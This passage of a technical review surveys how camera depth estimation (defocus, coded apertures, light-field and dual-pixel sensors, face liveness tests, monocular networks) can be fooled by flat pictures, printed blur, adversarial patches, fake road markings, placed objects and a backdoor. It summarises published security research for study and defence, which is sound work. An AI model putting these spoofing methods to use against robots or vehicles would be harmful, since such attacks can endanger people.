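For the 5 mm lens, blurring the print by 8.7 mm halves the estimated distance, so a poster 4 m away appears to be 2 m away. The estimate stays at half the true distance as the robot approaches, because the printed blur and the lens's defocus blur grow at the same rate. The forger needs to know only the aperture and focus setting.

Printed blur can push the depth estimate in only one direction, which depends on where the camera is focused. More blur makes a surface seem nearer if the focus is at infinity, and farther away if the focus is on the nearest surface. To push the estimate the other way, the forger would have to counteract the lens blur in advance by printing an exaggeratedly sharp picture, which works only until the required contrast exceeds what ink can provide.

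A second picture at a different focus setting can reveal the blur printed on the poster. In the first picture, with focus at infinity, the poster at 4 m has 6.7 pixels of blur, the same as a real object at 2 m. If the camera refocuses at 2 m, a real object there becomes sharp, but the poster still has 6.7 pixels of blur, made up of 3.3 pixels from the lens and 5.8 from the print, added as squares. Software can subtract the squared blur width in one picture from that in the other. The print's contribution is the same in both, so it cancels out, and the difference gives the true distance of 4 m.

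The Focal Split formula leads to the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues derive it for a flat surface with any brightness pattern, including one that is already blurred. Softening the print reduces Iₛ and ∇²I in the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. The published derivation includes this cancellation, but applying it to forged prints is a deduction. Changing the aperture instead of the focus should give the same protection, because the print's own blur is again the same in both pictures.

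This protection depends on detail surviving in the print. When both quantities are close to zero, noise dominates their ratio. Luo and Ferreira and their colleagues therefore give each pixel a confidence value and delete those below a threshold. A very blurry poster would then leave a hole in the depth map. A robot that treats missing depth as a possible obstacle would stop, but one that treats it as free space would drive into the poster.

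A network given differently blurred pictures does not necessarily rely on the change in blur. *Repurposing Marigold for Zero-Shot Metric Depth Estimation via Defocus Blur Cues* (2025) adds blur cues to a network that had already learned to estimate depth from ordinary pictures. Such a network may still respond to the perspective and familiar objects in a poster. An optical formula has no learned knowledge of scenes that a poster could exploit, but it leaves more gaps in the depth map.

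### Putting a pattern in the lens

A coded aperture adds depth information to a single picture. In *Image and Depth from a Conventional Camera with a Coded Aperture* (2007), Levin, Fergus and colleagues put a patterned mask in an otherwise conventional lens. An out-of-focus point of light then appears as a small image of the mask instead of a plain disc, and the size of that image depends on the point's distance from the plane of focus. In one of their examples, the recovered distances lie between roughly 2 and 3 m. They describe the depth as good enough to divide a photograph into layers with some help from a user, which is a more modest aim than steering a robot.

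Software finds the size of the kernel by trial. Shedligeri, Mohan and Mitra (2017), in *Data Driven Coded Aperture Design for Depth Recovery*, give a version of the procedure similar to Levin and colleagues':

1. Take a patch of the photograph and choose a candidate blur size.
2. Deblur the patch using the mask pattern at that size.
3. Blur the result again with the same pattern.
4. Compare it with the original patch, and repeat for the other sizes.

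The blur size with the smallest difference gives the distance. This works because a blur kernel removes stripes of certain widths from the image, and those widths depend on the kernel's size. If the software deblurs with the wrong size, it restores the wrong stripes and produces ripples, and blurring the result again doesn't reproduce the original patch. With a plain round aperture, some of the same widths go missing at different kernel sizes, so Levin and colleagues searched for a mask that removes different widths at each size.

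Their mask is symmetrical, so it can't show whether a point lies in front of the plane of focus or behind it. Masoudifar and Pourreza (2016), in *Image and Depth from a Single Defocused Image Using Coded Aperture Photography*, solve this with an asymmetrical mask. The blur kernel turns upside down when a point crosses the plane of focus, and deblurring with the wrong orientation leaves larger errors. They chose their pattern on a 7-by-7 grid, taking into account that every closed cell blocks light and increases the effect of noise.

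Shedligeri and colleagues used a neural network to design the mask. The network simulated the coded blur and estimated its size in patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and training adjusted both the mask and the network's parameters to reduce the errors. In simulation, the learned mask was about ten times better than earlier ones on a statistical measure of how different the blur sizes look. It also produced depth maps of untextured images on which the earlier methods failed. A completely blank patch looks the same at every blur size, so the network must have used either very faint texture or something other than blur.

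A phase plate, a transparent element whose thickness varies across the lens, can be used instead of a mask that blocks light. It redirects light to give the kernel a distinctive shape without darkening the picture much. Yan and Dansereau (2026), in *Differentiable Task-Driven Coded Aperture Camera Design with 3D Gaussian Scene Representations*, tested both on a fixed simulated camera with the same earlier depth method. At two noise levels, the errors were 0.131 and 0.133 m with the phase plate, and 0.126 and 0.128 m with the mask.

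Yan and Dansereau's own system, intended for a robot that grasps nearby objects, optimised the mask, lens, focus, sensor and network together. It reduced the errors to 0.110 and 0.117 m. At the lower noise level, the optimised lens was only about 1 mm wide, compared with about 8 mm for the fixed camera. By the blur formula, objects beyond its focus distance of 0.45 m would have blur kernels at most about 3 pixels wide. A small aperture also helped with the system's other task, producing a sharp picture. But an improvement in depth with so little blur suggests that the network learned a good deal from the scenes' appearance, which a printed picture can reproduce. The tests make this more likely because they used new views of scenes the network had trained on.

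*Single-Image Depth from Defocus with Coded Aperture and Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) separates the optical calculation from the learned knowledge more clearly. The method uses a calibrated model of the coded blur to check each proposed depth map against the photograph. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to generate realistic pictures together with their depth, to favour plausible scenes among those that fit. The paper states that the code helps to separate the scene's texture from the lens blur, which a blurred print is meant to confuse.

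### Can a coded blur be printed?

An attacker could blur a picture with the shape of the mask and print the result. None of these coded-aperture papers tests this attack. Its success would depend mainly on where the print is placed, because the camera's lens will blur the print again.

Consider stripes of one width. Let K(true) be the fraction of their contrast that the lens preserves at the print's actual distance, and K(false) the fraction it would preserve at the distance the forger wants. If a real scene would have contrast P, the print needs contrast

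P·K(false)/K(true)

At the plane of focus, K(true) is 1 for every stripe the camera can resolve, so a forger can place a print there that shows the coded blur exactly as it should appear. No analysis of a single picture from the camera will distinguish the print from a real object.

Elsewhere the forger has to compensate for the lens. If the mask completely removes stripes of a certain width at the print's distance, K(true) is zero and no ink can restore them. For widths close to such a gap, the print would need more contrast than black ink on white paper can give. A real object at the false distance would normally show some of the missing stripes, so their absence is evidence against the print. A convincing print should therefore be harder to make when the mask has many gaps. According to Shedligeri and colleagues, such masks are also better for measuring depth, while masks without gaps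 are better for recovering a sharp picture.

Gaussian blur is the easiest to forge because it removes no stripe width completely and two Gaussian blurs combine into a wider one. If real lenses are as close to Gaussian as Saadat argues, a print can imitate any larger blur from a plain lens almost perfectly. Forged disc blur leaves more evidence in the image, because two disc blurs don't combine into a larger disc.

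Even a perfect coded print has a weakness when the robot moves closer, because the print leaves the plane of focus and the lens adds a second coded blur to the printed one. Taking another picture at a different focus would have the same effect without moving the robot.

### Two views through one lens

Dual-pixel and light-field cameras can detect a blurred print from a single exposure because they record light from different parts of the lens separately. *Facial Depth and Normal Estimation using Single Dual-Pixel Camera* (Kang, Choe and colleagues, 2021) treats the two half-images of a dual-pixel sensor as a stereo pair with a baseline of less than about a millimetre. The disparity is usually within 4 pixels in either direction. It is zero in the plane of focus and has opposite signs on either side, so it shows whether a point is nearer or farther than that plane.

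Matching the two half-images is harder than matching a stereo pair because the disparity exists only where the picture is blurred. Kang and colleagues collected 135,744 photographs of 101 people's faces, taken from 80 to 110 cm away, and trained a network on the photographs of 76 of those people. They measured the true shape of each face with a projector and several lamps. Smooth skin was particularly hard to match because it has few details.

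A light-field camera divides the lens into many parts instead of two, usually with an array of tiny lenses in front of the sensor. Each part gives a slightly different view. Software can compare these views as a stereo system with a very short baseline would, both vertically and horizontally. It can also shift and add them to create pictures at different focus settings, giving a full focus sweep from one exposure. Levin and colleagues, who proposed their mask as a simpler alternative, noted that light-field cameras need more complicated hardware and yield final images with fewer pixels.

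An ordinary print can't reproduce this shift. Both sides of the lens receive light from the same paper, so any blur or double outline in the picture appears in both views, and the shift between them still corresponds to the paper's distance. An ordinary screen has the same limitation, and changing its picture rapidly doesn't help because the camera records all the views at once.

The forger would need a display that sends different pictures in slightly different directions, as glasses-free 3D screens already do for a viewer's two eyes. A screen 1 m away has to separate directions about 7 degrees apart to give different pictures to two cameras 120 mm apart, but about 0.1 degrees apart to do the same for the two halves of a 5 mm lens. A 3D screen that gives a pair of cameras convincing disparity would therefore usually still appear flat through each lens. Here a single lens should resist spoofing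 better than stereo if the screen is close enough for its blur to be measurable, although no experiment in these papers tests this.

### Secret masks and random focus

Keeping the mask secret would probably not protect the robot for long, because every out-of-focus point of light takes the mask's shape. Luo and colleagues measured their own camera's blur kernels by photographing a white LED, and a forger could learn much the same from one suitable picture taken by the robot. Buying another robot of the same model would also reveal the mask, unless each robot had a different one.

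Choosing focus settings at random is more promising, but mainly against a screen that changes. Software can already expose a static print by comparing two known focus settings, so randomness adds little there. With a changing screen, the forger has to show the right picture at the right moment. If the camera chooses randomly among eight focus settings for each exposure, a forger who guesses has a 1 in 8 chance of being right on any one exposure and a 1 in 512 chance of being right three times in a row. This assumes that a wrong guess produces a noticeable inconsistency and that the forger can't detect the setting and respond before the exposure ends.

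A camera that takes both pictures at once, as Focal Split and SpiderCam do with fixed optics, blocks the same attack without random settings. Random optics would also be laborious to calibrate. To calibrate SpiderCam's single optical arrangement, Ferreira and colleagues photographed a textured board at 56 distances and fitted separate constants for 16 zones of the image. A camera with eight settings might need eight such calibrations. Changing masks between exposures also requires a programmable aperture, because swapping them by hand could shift the viewpoint, as Masoudifar and Pourreza note when discussing an earlier pair of masks.

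### Blank walls, movement and distance

These methods also fail without an attacker on surfaces such as a uniformly painted wall, which looks the same in and out of focus. Luo and colleagues note that every passive method has this problem, including stereo. Their camera and SpiderCam leave such areas out of the depth map, while methods that fill in the gaps rely on neighbouring pixels or learned expectations.

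Ranganathan and Gkioulekas found that many apparently blank surfaces have usable detail. Microscopic roughness makes reflected light waves interfere, which produces a fine grain called speckle. Different colours produce different grain, so the patterns normally average out. A filter that passes only a narrow band of colour makes the grain visible, and the researchers used this grain to recover the shapes of plain objects in sunlight and under ceiling lamps. With a filter that passed a 10-nanometre band, the camera needed 32 times the exposure to restore the original brightness, though depth maps began to improve at 4 times the exposure. The method may not help under overcast skies or on translucent materials.

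Speckle might also help against a heavily blurred print. It comes from the paper's surface, so it should be sharpest at the paper's true distance however blurred the picture is. However, paper scatters some light beneath its surface, which weakens speckle. The researchers did not test this use.

Movement is a problem for any method that takes pictures one after another. *Camera-Independent Single Image Depth Estimation from Defocus Blur* notes that a focus sweep assumes a stationary scene, and that software must also correct for the slight change in the field of view when a lens refocuses. The errors can easily exceed the blur being measured. If a robot turns at 30 degrees a second and takes two pictures 10 milliseconds apart, the image moves 14 pixels in the example camera, while the blur may be only a few pixels wide. *Learning Depth from Focus in the Wild* (Won and Jeon, 2022) mentions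 earlier work that trained a network to cope with movement during a sweep. Taking the pictures simultaneously is a more direct solution, and SpiderCam produced usable depth even for objects with visible motion blur.

Small, inexpensive lenses don't focus equally well across the image. When Ferreira and colleagues used one set of constants for the whole image instead of a separate set for each zone, the range of distances measured to within 10% error shrank from 0.43–0.99 m to 0.51–0.82 m in offline processing.

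Distance is the hardest limit with a small lens, as the geometry predicts. *Focus on defocus* (2020) puts the useful range at 2 m for its camera settings. *Deep Depth from Focal Stack with Defocus Model for Camera-Setting Invariance* (2022) reports that blur was useful only at short distances in one of its data sets. Its own method, which models blur explicitly, suffered more from this than a competing network, which probably compensated by using the appearance of the scene. Using appearance improves accuracy on ordinary scenes, but it also lets a network stop relying on blur as distance grows without any obvious change in its depth map.

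Recent systems show how short the tested ranges still are:

| System | Distance | Error | Speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, Focal Split | 0.4–1.2 m | Under 5% by their definition of working range; Ferreira and colleagues list it at 10% | 2.1 maps a second | Working camera |
| Ferreira and colleagues, SpiderCam | 0.45–0.97 m | Under 10% | 32.5 maps a second | Working camera, textured boards |
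| Jackson and colleagues | 0.1–10 m | 0.109 m root-mean-square | Offline, on a 72-core computer | Indoor photographs with artificial blur |
| Yan and Dansereau | Close range | 0.110–0.117 m root-mean-square | Not a speed test | Simulated camera |

Higher accuracy is possible over a smaller range. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2014 system with an error of 0.5%, but only between 77 and 80 cm. Ueda and colleagues recovered the main structure of their real scenes. They attributed the remaining errors partly to the limited sensitivity of blur and to training on synthetic images.

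A range of one metre may be enough for a robot arm reaching for a cup. But a delivery robot travelling at 1.5 m/s would cover that distance in two-thirds of a second, so it would need another source of depth to notice a painted wall sooner.

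## Tests of focus and blur against flat pictures

The most direct tests of focus and blur against deception come from face recognition. A phone that recognises its owner from one ordinary picture may also unlock for a photograph of the owner, so engineers add a liveness test, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. The simplest way to cheat this test is a flat-picture attack, in which someone shows the camera a print, screen or painting instead of the real scene. The short range of a small lens matters little here, because people usually hold a phone well within a metre of their face.

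A liveness test only has to detect whether the nose is nearer the camera than the ears, which doesn't require a full depth map. On a real face, the tip of the nose is roughly 10 cm nearer, while on a print held square to the camera, the nose and ears are at almost the same distance.

The test can wrongly accept a fake or wrongly reject a real face. The half total error rate is the average of these two error rates, so a test that accepts 2% of fakes and rejects 4% of real faces has a half total error rate of 3%. The average classification error rate is another name for the same average. Some studies instead report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Random guessing gives 50% on all three measures.

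### Focusing on the nose and then the ears

Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Face liveness detection using variable focusing*, took two pictures of each face in quick succession at different focus settings and compared the pixel values. Refocusing sharpens some parts of a real face and blurs others, but it affects a flat print almost evenly. The method detected every fake within a given depth of field, which is the range of distances that look sharp at one focus setting. This result covers only the fakes, so it doesn't show whether the method also accepted real faces.

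A larger study, *Face Liveness Detection Using Defocus* (Kim, Ban and Lee, 2015), counted both kinds of error. The researchers photographed 24 people and prints of their faces from 20 to 55 cm away, using a mirrorless camera with focal lengths of 16 to 35 mm. They took 1,492 pairs of pictures of real faces and 1,492 pairs of prints, focusing one picture in each pair on the nose and the other on the ears. They used different people for training, setting the threshold and the final test.

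Their program scores the sharpness around every pixel in both pictures, subtracts one set of scores from the other and adds up the differences in each column. The totals form a hump across a real face, because the nose is in the middle and the ears are at the sides, and a nearly flat line across a print. The program fits a quadratic curve to the totals and passes the curve's coefficients to a classifier, along with comparisons of the pictures' fine detail and edge directions.

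The half total error rate was 3.29% with a depth of field of up to 4 cm and rose to 6.51% with a depth of field of up to 16 cm. On those same 16 cm pictures, the 2013 method's rate was 20.8%. The error rose because a depth of field of 16 cm can take in the whole face, so moving the focus from the nose to the ears changes the picture very little.

The separate results for each feature are more informative than the combined score. The best sharpness measure had an error of 1.64% at the shallowest depth of field, lower than the combination's, but 8.93% at the deepest. The edge comparison's error rose only from 5.67% to 7.75%. Because the edge comparison depends so little on defocus, it probably also responds to something else, such as the texture of the paper or a living person's small movements between the two exposures. If so, some of the robustness that Kim, Ban and Lee gained by combining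 features is unrelated to depth.

The researchers repeated the experiment with an inexpensive webcam about 20 cm from the subject, stepping its lens through 41 positions. Half total error rates were 3.02% for prints and 3.15% for pictures on a tablet, based on 94 sequences of real faces, 240 of prints and 120 of the tablet. However, they located the eyes, nose and ears by hand. A phone would have to find these automatically, and any mistakes would add to the error.

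### Networks that learn the screen instead of the focus

*DoFNet*, by Jeong, Choi and colleagues, uses two focus settings to detect a different fraud, in which someone making an insurance claim or an online sale photographs a picture on a screen and submits the result as a photo of a real object. Their phone app takes one picture focused on the object in the centre and another focused on the background. A real object blurs in the second picture, but refocusing changes little when the object and background are both on a screen, at the same distance from the camera.

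The data set contains 2,752 pairs of pictures taken with five models of phone. The researchers photographed objects such as shoes, cosmetics and drinks directly, then photographed images of them shown on an iMac, a Samsung monitor and a projector. An ordinary neural network given both pictures in each pair was 100% accurate when the fakes came from the iMac it had trained on. Its accuracy fell to 88% on the Samsung monitor and 56% on the projector, which is close to guessing. The network had mostly learned the visual flaws of one screen, which were easier to detect than the change of focus.

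Jeong and colleagues countered this by changing the training. They labelled every centre-focused picture shown alone as "screen", even if the object was real, so detecting screen flaws in those pictures did not help the network. Background-focused pictures kept their true labels, because the blurred object in them is evidence of real depth. After training on one display, the revised network was 62% to 98% accurate on the others, with the lowest accuracy when it was trained on the projector and tested on the iMac. After training on two displays, it was 82% to 95% accurate on the third.

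High accuracy on the kinds of fakes a network saw in training is therefore weak evidence that it uses an optical depth cue, even when the camera provides one. Most of the face studies used the same kinds of print and screen for training and testing, so their results deserve less weight on this question.

### Several views through one lens

A light-field camera needs only one exposure. In *Face Liveness Detection Using a Light Field Camera*, Kim, Ban and Lee (2014) photographed 50 people indoors with a Lytro, an early consumer model. The attacks were flat prints, prints bent around a face and pictures on an iPad.

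The main test examines the edge of the jaw while the camera is focused on the nose. Each of the camera's tiny lenses sits in front of a small patch of pixels that receive light from different directions. Light from beyond the plane of focus crosses over before it reaches the patch, so where the jaw of a real face meets the background, the light and dark sides of the patch are reversed. On a print, the jaw is nearly as well focused as the nose, so the reversal is hard to detect.

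The half total error rate for flat prints was 3.39% against a plain background and 4.10% against a cluttered one. For the iPad, it was 0.89% and 1.09%. The researchers attribute the better iPad results partly to the irregular light a screen emits, which isn't a depth cue. When too little of the jaw was visible, the program compared neighbouring views instead. Overall accuracy with both tests ranged from 94.78% to 99.36%, depending on the attack and background.

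The 2013 two-focus method did worse on the same light-field data. The researchers used software to produce one picture focused on the nose and another focused on the ears. The method was at most 87.26% accurate, and it did worst on bent prints, which have some depth of their own. The two refocused pictures differed too little because the camera's depth of field was large compared with the depth of a face.

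Liu, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Light field-based face liveness detection with convolutional neural networks*, found the same problem with a later Lytro camera. They photographed 46 people from 0.9 m and used 328 pictures of real faces and 596 of fakes, divided almost equally among flat prints, bent prints and screens. An earlier method that compares refocused images had an average classification error rate of 33.0%, compared with 2.8% for a neural network given the raw light-field pattern around the eyes.

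Liu and colleagues also trained the same network on ordinary pictures of the eyes, and the error was 0.099. The light-field data therefore removed more than two-thirds of the errors, but the network could already recognise most of the fakes from their appearance. They report splitting the samples randomly into training and test sets and do not mention keeping each person's pictures in the same set, so the error might be higher for people whose pictures were not used in training.

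Dual-pixel sensors provide only two views, but phones already use them for autofocus. In *Single-Shot Face Anti-Spoofing for Dual Pixel Camera*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained one network to make a depth map from the two half-images, which have a baseline of about 1 mm. A second network classifies the map as a real face or a flat attack. They tested the system against photographs and screens, and report better results than with other stereo and phase-based methods of estimating depth.

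It is hard to tell how much of such a depth map of a face comes from measurement. In the dual-pixel study by Kang and colleagues, the average depth error was 2.9 mm, but a network given only an ordinary picture of the same faces had an error of just 6.6 mm. The faces were all at similar distances, and faces have similar shapes. A network trained only on real faces could therefore produce a convincing nose in the depth map of a printed face, even if the two half-images showed no such relief.

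### Testing whether disparity fits a plane

Weitzner, Mendlovic and Giryes (2020), in *Face Authentication from Grayscale Coded Light Field*, rely on geometry instead of learned face shapes. Any flat surface satisfies an equation of the form aX + bY + Z = c, where X and Y are sideways and vertical position, Z is distance, and a, b and c are constants. In this notation the usual stereo relation is Z = Bf/d, where B is the baseline, and the disparity d and the lens-to-sensor distance f are both in pixels. A point at position (x, y) from the centre of the image has X = xZ/f and Y = yZ/f. Substituting these into the equation of the surface gives

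d = (B/c)·(ax + by + f)

Only x and y vary on the right side of the equation, so disparity changes at a steady rate across the image of a flat surface, even a tilted one. Measurements at three points that are not in a line therefore determine the disparity everywhere else on the surface. Disparities measured on a real nose or eye socket depart from this pattern.

The program measures disparity at three points and, assuming the face is flat, fits a plane to them. It uses the plane to shift the left view, then compares the shifted view with the right view the camera recorded. A close match indicates a print or a screen. The proposed camera would have a mask that lets some pixels record only one view. With half the light blocked at random, about a quarter of the pixels would record only the left view and another quarter only the right. These pixels are enough for the test, so the program would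 not need to reconstruct the full images.

On real captures, the average classification error rate was 0.039, compared with 0.08 for an earlier method that uses the depth of facial landmarks. On synthetic faces, the rates were 0.004 and 0.05. The prototype recorded its views one after another without a mask, and the researchers simulated the coding afterwards, so the real captures did not test the complete camera.

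The sample was also small, with only 35 views of flat or curved fakes against 459 pairs of views of real faces. Weitzner and colleagues used equal numbers of real and fake examples and kept a quarter of them for testing, which implies about 17 pictures per test, so the gap between 0.039 and 0.08 amounts to less than one picture. They averaged over 50 random divisions of the data, but every division drew on the same 35 fakes. Curved prints fitted a plane less well than flat ones but still better than most real faces, and no threshold cleanly separated the real and fake examples.

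### Printed faces in front of two cameras

Stereo cameras can apply the same idea with a much wider baseline. *Do We Need Depth in State-Of-The-Art Face Authentication?* (Livne, Aviv and colleagues, 2020) used two cameras 30 mm apart, with people less than a metre away. Its network detected 99.8% of 510 pictures of printed faces and 96.2% of 446 pictures of screens, and it accepted 97.2% of 3,580 pictures of real people.

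This result is more convincing because Livne and colleagues trained the network with simulated fakes rather than real prints or screens. They made the fakes from pictures of real faces by calculating how each picture would look to the two cameras if it were flat. The fakes had no paper texture, visible edges or reflections, so the network could not learn to rely on those cues. It still detected real prints and screens, which suggests that it used the geometry.

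Huang, Zhou and Chen (2023), in *IFAST*, collected a much larger stereo set, about 340,000 pairs of near-infrared images taken from 0.5 to 1.5 m. The attacks were faces printed on several kinds of paper. They left out screens because a face on a screen is unrecognisable in their near-infrared images. The equal error rate was 0.37% for their own system and 0.81% when they replaced its disparity network with block matching, a decades-old method that compares small patches of the two images. A version of Wu and colleagues' network, retrained on these stereo pairs, had an error of 1.44%. All three systems used images from two cameras, so the results do not compare dual-pixel sensors with stereo.

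In these tests the classifier also received one of the ordinary images. When Huang and colleagues gave their classifier only the disparity map, its error rose from 0.37% to 0.84%, so it relied mainly on depth, but appearance helped. The error also varied with conditions, reaching 4.2% in a test on one person's face against one kind of paper, compared with 4.9% to 37% for eight methods that use a single image.

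The table compares the lens and stereo results. The figures for Livne and colleagues are half total error rates calculated from their detection rates.

| Study | Depth cue | Distance | Attacks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Ban and Lee (2015) | Two focus settings | 0.2–0.55 m | Prints | 3.3–6.5%, rising with depth of field |
| Liu and colleagues | Light field | 0.9 m | Flat and bent prints, screens | 2.8% |
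| Weitzner and colleagues | Light field, simulated coding | Not stated | Flat and curved fakes | 3.9% |
| Livne and colleagues | Stereo, 30 mm baseline | Under 1 m | Prints; screens | 1.5%; 3.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Near-infrared stereo | 0.5–1.5 m | Prints | 0.4% |

Stereo has the lowest errors for prints, but every study used different people, pictures and cameras. The near-infrared system also had far more training data than the others. At these distances both approaches stop most ordinary prints, and the results don't suggest that a single lens resists them better than stereo.

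### From faces to robots

Distance is the most obvious obstacle to using these results for robots. With the 5 mm example lens, the 10 cm between nose and ears produces 4.4 pixels of blur when the face is half a metre away. At 2 m, the same depth produces 0.3 pixels of blur, while the 120 mm stereo pair gives 7.6 pixels of disparity. But scenes usually contain much more depth than a face, so at 2 m a picture of a long corridor is much easier to detect than a printed face.

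A liveness test is also designed for a known subject, so it can check for a nose in the middle and ears at the sides, and treat a flat surface as a fake. A robot can't treat flat surfaces as fakes, because real walls, doors and floors are flat too. The plane test would flag a plain wall as readily as a wall with a corridor painted on it. The robot needs the distance to the wall, and none of the error rates in the table measures how accurately a system estimates distance.

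Mistakes also have different consequences for a phone and a robot. A phone that rejects its owner can try again, perhaps after asking the owner to move closer. A robot that checked 30 frames a second and wrongly rejected 3% of them would raise a false alarm about once a second. Combining frames would reduce the number of alarms, but if the same difficult surface causes an error in every frame, the reduction would be smaller than if the errors were independent.

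Masks and three-dimensional models are a serious weakness for face recognition but matter less for depth measurement. Weitzner and colleagues acknowledge that a model made from a scan of someone's face would fool their system and most others that rely on depth. Huang and colleagues left such models out of their data because they are costly and rare. A mask fools face recognition by copying the shape of another person's face. A robot's depth camera only has to measure the distance to the mask correctly, since the robot should avoid hitting the mask too. Attacks that change the measured distance are more worrying for a robot.

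The face studies tested few attacks designed to defeat the depth cue. Most attackers simply held up an ordinary print or screen. Bending the print is a small step towards adapting the attack, and it gave the 2013 focus method its worst results on light-field data. None of the two-focus experiments used a screen that changed its picture as the camera refocused. Adapting an attack to the sensor can make a large difference. In *Spoofing 3D Face Authentication with A Single Photo*, a plain photograph failed against a commercial face login with an active depth sensor, but an attack tailored to that sensor succeeded.

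## Depth estimated from one ordinary picture by neural networks

The most common way to get depth from a single camera is to give one ordinary picture to a monocular depth network. The network estimates distance from how the scene looks, without a focus sweep or coded blur and usually without a record of the lens settings. An attacker can therefore change the estimate by changing the scene's appearance. In experiments, printed stickers, false road markings and a ladder have shifted the estimated distance of other objects by metres.

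### Learning distance from examples

Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, distinguish two main ways to train a network to estimate depth from one picture. Supervised training uses pictures paired with distances measured by lidar or a depth camera, and adjusts the network until its estimates come close to those distances.

Self-supervised training uses stereo pairs or successive video frames instead of measured distances. With a stereo pair, the network estimates a depth map for the left picture, and software uses that map to calculate where each point should appear in the right picture. The software shifts the pixels to those positions and compares the result with the real right picture. Wrong depths produce a mismatch, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The second camera is needed only during training. On the robot, the network works from one view,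 so it cannot compare two views to check whether a painting is flat.

According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), developers now start with large networks, such as DINOv2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion, that are already trained on huge image collections. They then train these networks further on pictures paired with depth data. Many of the resulting models produce relative depth, which shows how surfaces are arranged from near to far but has no fixed scale in metres.

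### Where an object meets the ground

Two simple relations give an object's distance Z from a single picture. The pinhole formula is Z = fH/h, where f is the camera's focal length, H is the object's true height and h is its height in the image. If the object stands on flat ground, its distance is also Z = fY/y, where Y is the camera's height above the ground and y is how far below the horizon the object touches the ground in the image. *GVDepth* (2024), a depth method for ground vehicles, points out that the first relation requires the object's true size and the second requires a camera in a fixed position relative to the ground.

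Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested whether a network called MonoDepth had learned to estimate an object's distance from its size or from its vertical position in the picture. They pasted cars into pictures from KITTI, a standard collection of driving scenes, and changed the cars' size and position separately. The estimated distance increased roughly as it should when they moved a car up the picture without shrinking it, but did not change when they shrank the car and kept its lower edge in place.

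Estimating distance from an object's height in the picture requires knowing where the horizon is, and MonoDepth only partly corrected for a tilted camera. When van Dijk and de Croon cropped pictures to imitate tilting, the horizon in the depth map moved about 71% as far as the real one. For a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, the base of a car 50 m away is 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If the camera dips by one degree and the network corrects for only 71% of the change, its estimate of the car's distance will rise to about 60 m.

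The network also needed a clear edge where an object met the ground. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the depth map showed flat road in their place. Both appeared once the researchers added a dark shadow underneath, like the one under a car, although the fridge showed up only as far as the gap between its doors. The depth map also showed an almost complete car when only the car's bottom and side edges were left in the picture. An attacker could therefore try to make an obstacle appear in the depth map by drawing an edge, or disappear from it by hiding one.

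These results come from one network trained on one set of driving pictures, but later work supports the importance of the ground. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Road Markings*, calculated how strongly each pixel affected the estimated depth of an object in eight networks. In all eight, the road near the object strongly affected the estimate. The researchers suggest that a road of constant width gives the network a scale for judging the size of whatever stands on it.

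*DepthCues* (2024), a benchmark for large vision models, covers six cues that people use to judge depth: elevation, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture gradient. Painters use all six to suggest depth on a flat canvas, so none of them guarantees that the depth is real.

### From altered pixels to printed patterns

The earliest attacks changed the digital image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, made a chosen car seem three to four times as far away as it was, for example 80 m instead of 20 m. With access to the network's parameters, an attacker can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel will increase the estimated distance. Each change can be too small to notice, but thousands of them together produce a large error in the estimate.

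An attacker who can interfere with training can also plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen visual trigger. *BadDepth* (2025) describes one that changes the estimated depth of particular cars.

Most attackers can't access the pixels or the training data, so they have to put a pattern in the scene. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) describes its printed patch as the first physical attack on depth networks. A printed pattern has to work at different sizes and angles and in different light, so researchers optimise it over many random variations of the scene.

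Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, designed a patch to change the estimated depth of a whole car, not just the area it covered. The patch took up one-ninth of the car's rear and resembled dirt or rust. In simulated scenes with the car 7 m away, it caused mean depth errors of 16.8, 15.2 and 6.3 m in three networks. In the first network, Monodepth2, the error ranged from 3.2 to 15.0 m across nine fixed patch positions and reached 16.8 m only with a search for the most sensitive area.

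Liu, Wu and colleagues moved the pattern from the car to the road, where one patch could affect the estimated depth of any obstacle behind it. Their patch was as wide as the lane, about 4.5 m long and disguised as a road marking. The obstacle stood at its far edge, about 12 m from the camera. Across eight networks, the patch increased estimated depth by an average of 151%, ranging from 31% for one network to 449% for another. Liu, Wu and colleagues equate the average increase to estimating 12 m as 30 m, but that conversion assumes that each network's relative depth is proportional to distance, which is not true of all such networks.

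A flat patch works poorly from the side, so Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, covered a whole vehicle with a repeating texture. They optimised this attack, 3D²Fool, in a driving simulator, using views from all around the car and artificial rain and fog. It caused a mean error of 12.75 m in Monodepth2, compared with 3.07 m for a random texture. The pattern from Cheng and colleagues' method, repeated over the car in the same way, caused an error of 5.62 m, although that method was designed for a single patch.

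### Ordinary objects in awkward places

An attack can work without any strange pattern. In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) placed common objects such as ladders, flags and clumps of grass where they would disturb the perspective of another object. In one example, a ladder made a distant tree seem almost as near as the ladder. In another, a traffic sign hid the foot of a tree and made the tree seem to stand among more distant ones, which is consistent with van Dijk and de Croon's finding about ground contact.

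A search program tried different objects, positions and angles and kept those that changed the depth map most. It needed only the network's output, not its parameters. Across 500 KITTI scenes, the mean change in the target's depth was 14.75 m. Flags and barrier poles worked best, with median changes of 26 and 21 m, probably because a tall, thin object can appear joined to a distant one in the picture. Bulky roadblocks changed the depth by only about 4 m. The search maximised the change in either direction, so an attacker could not choose beforehand whether the target would seem nearer or farther.

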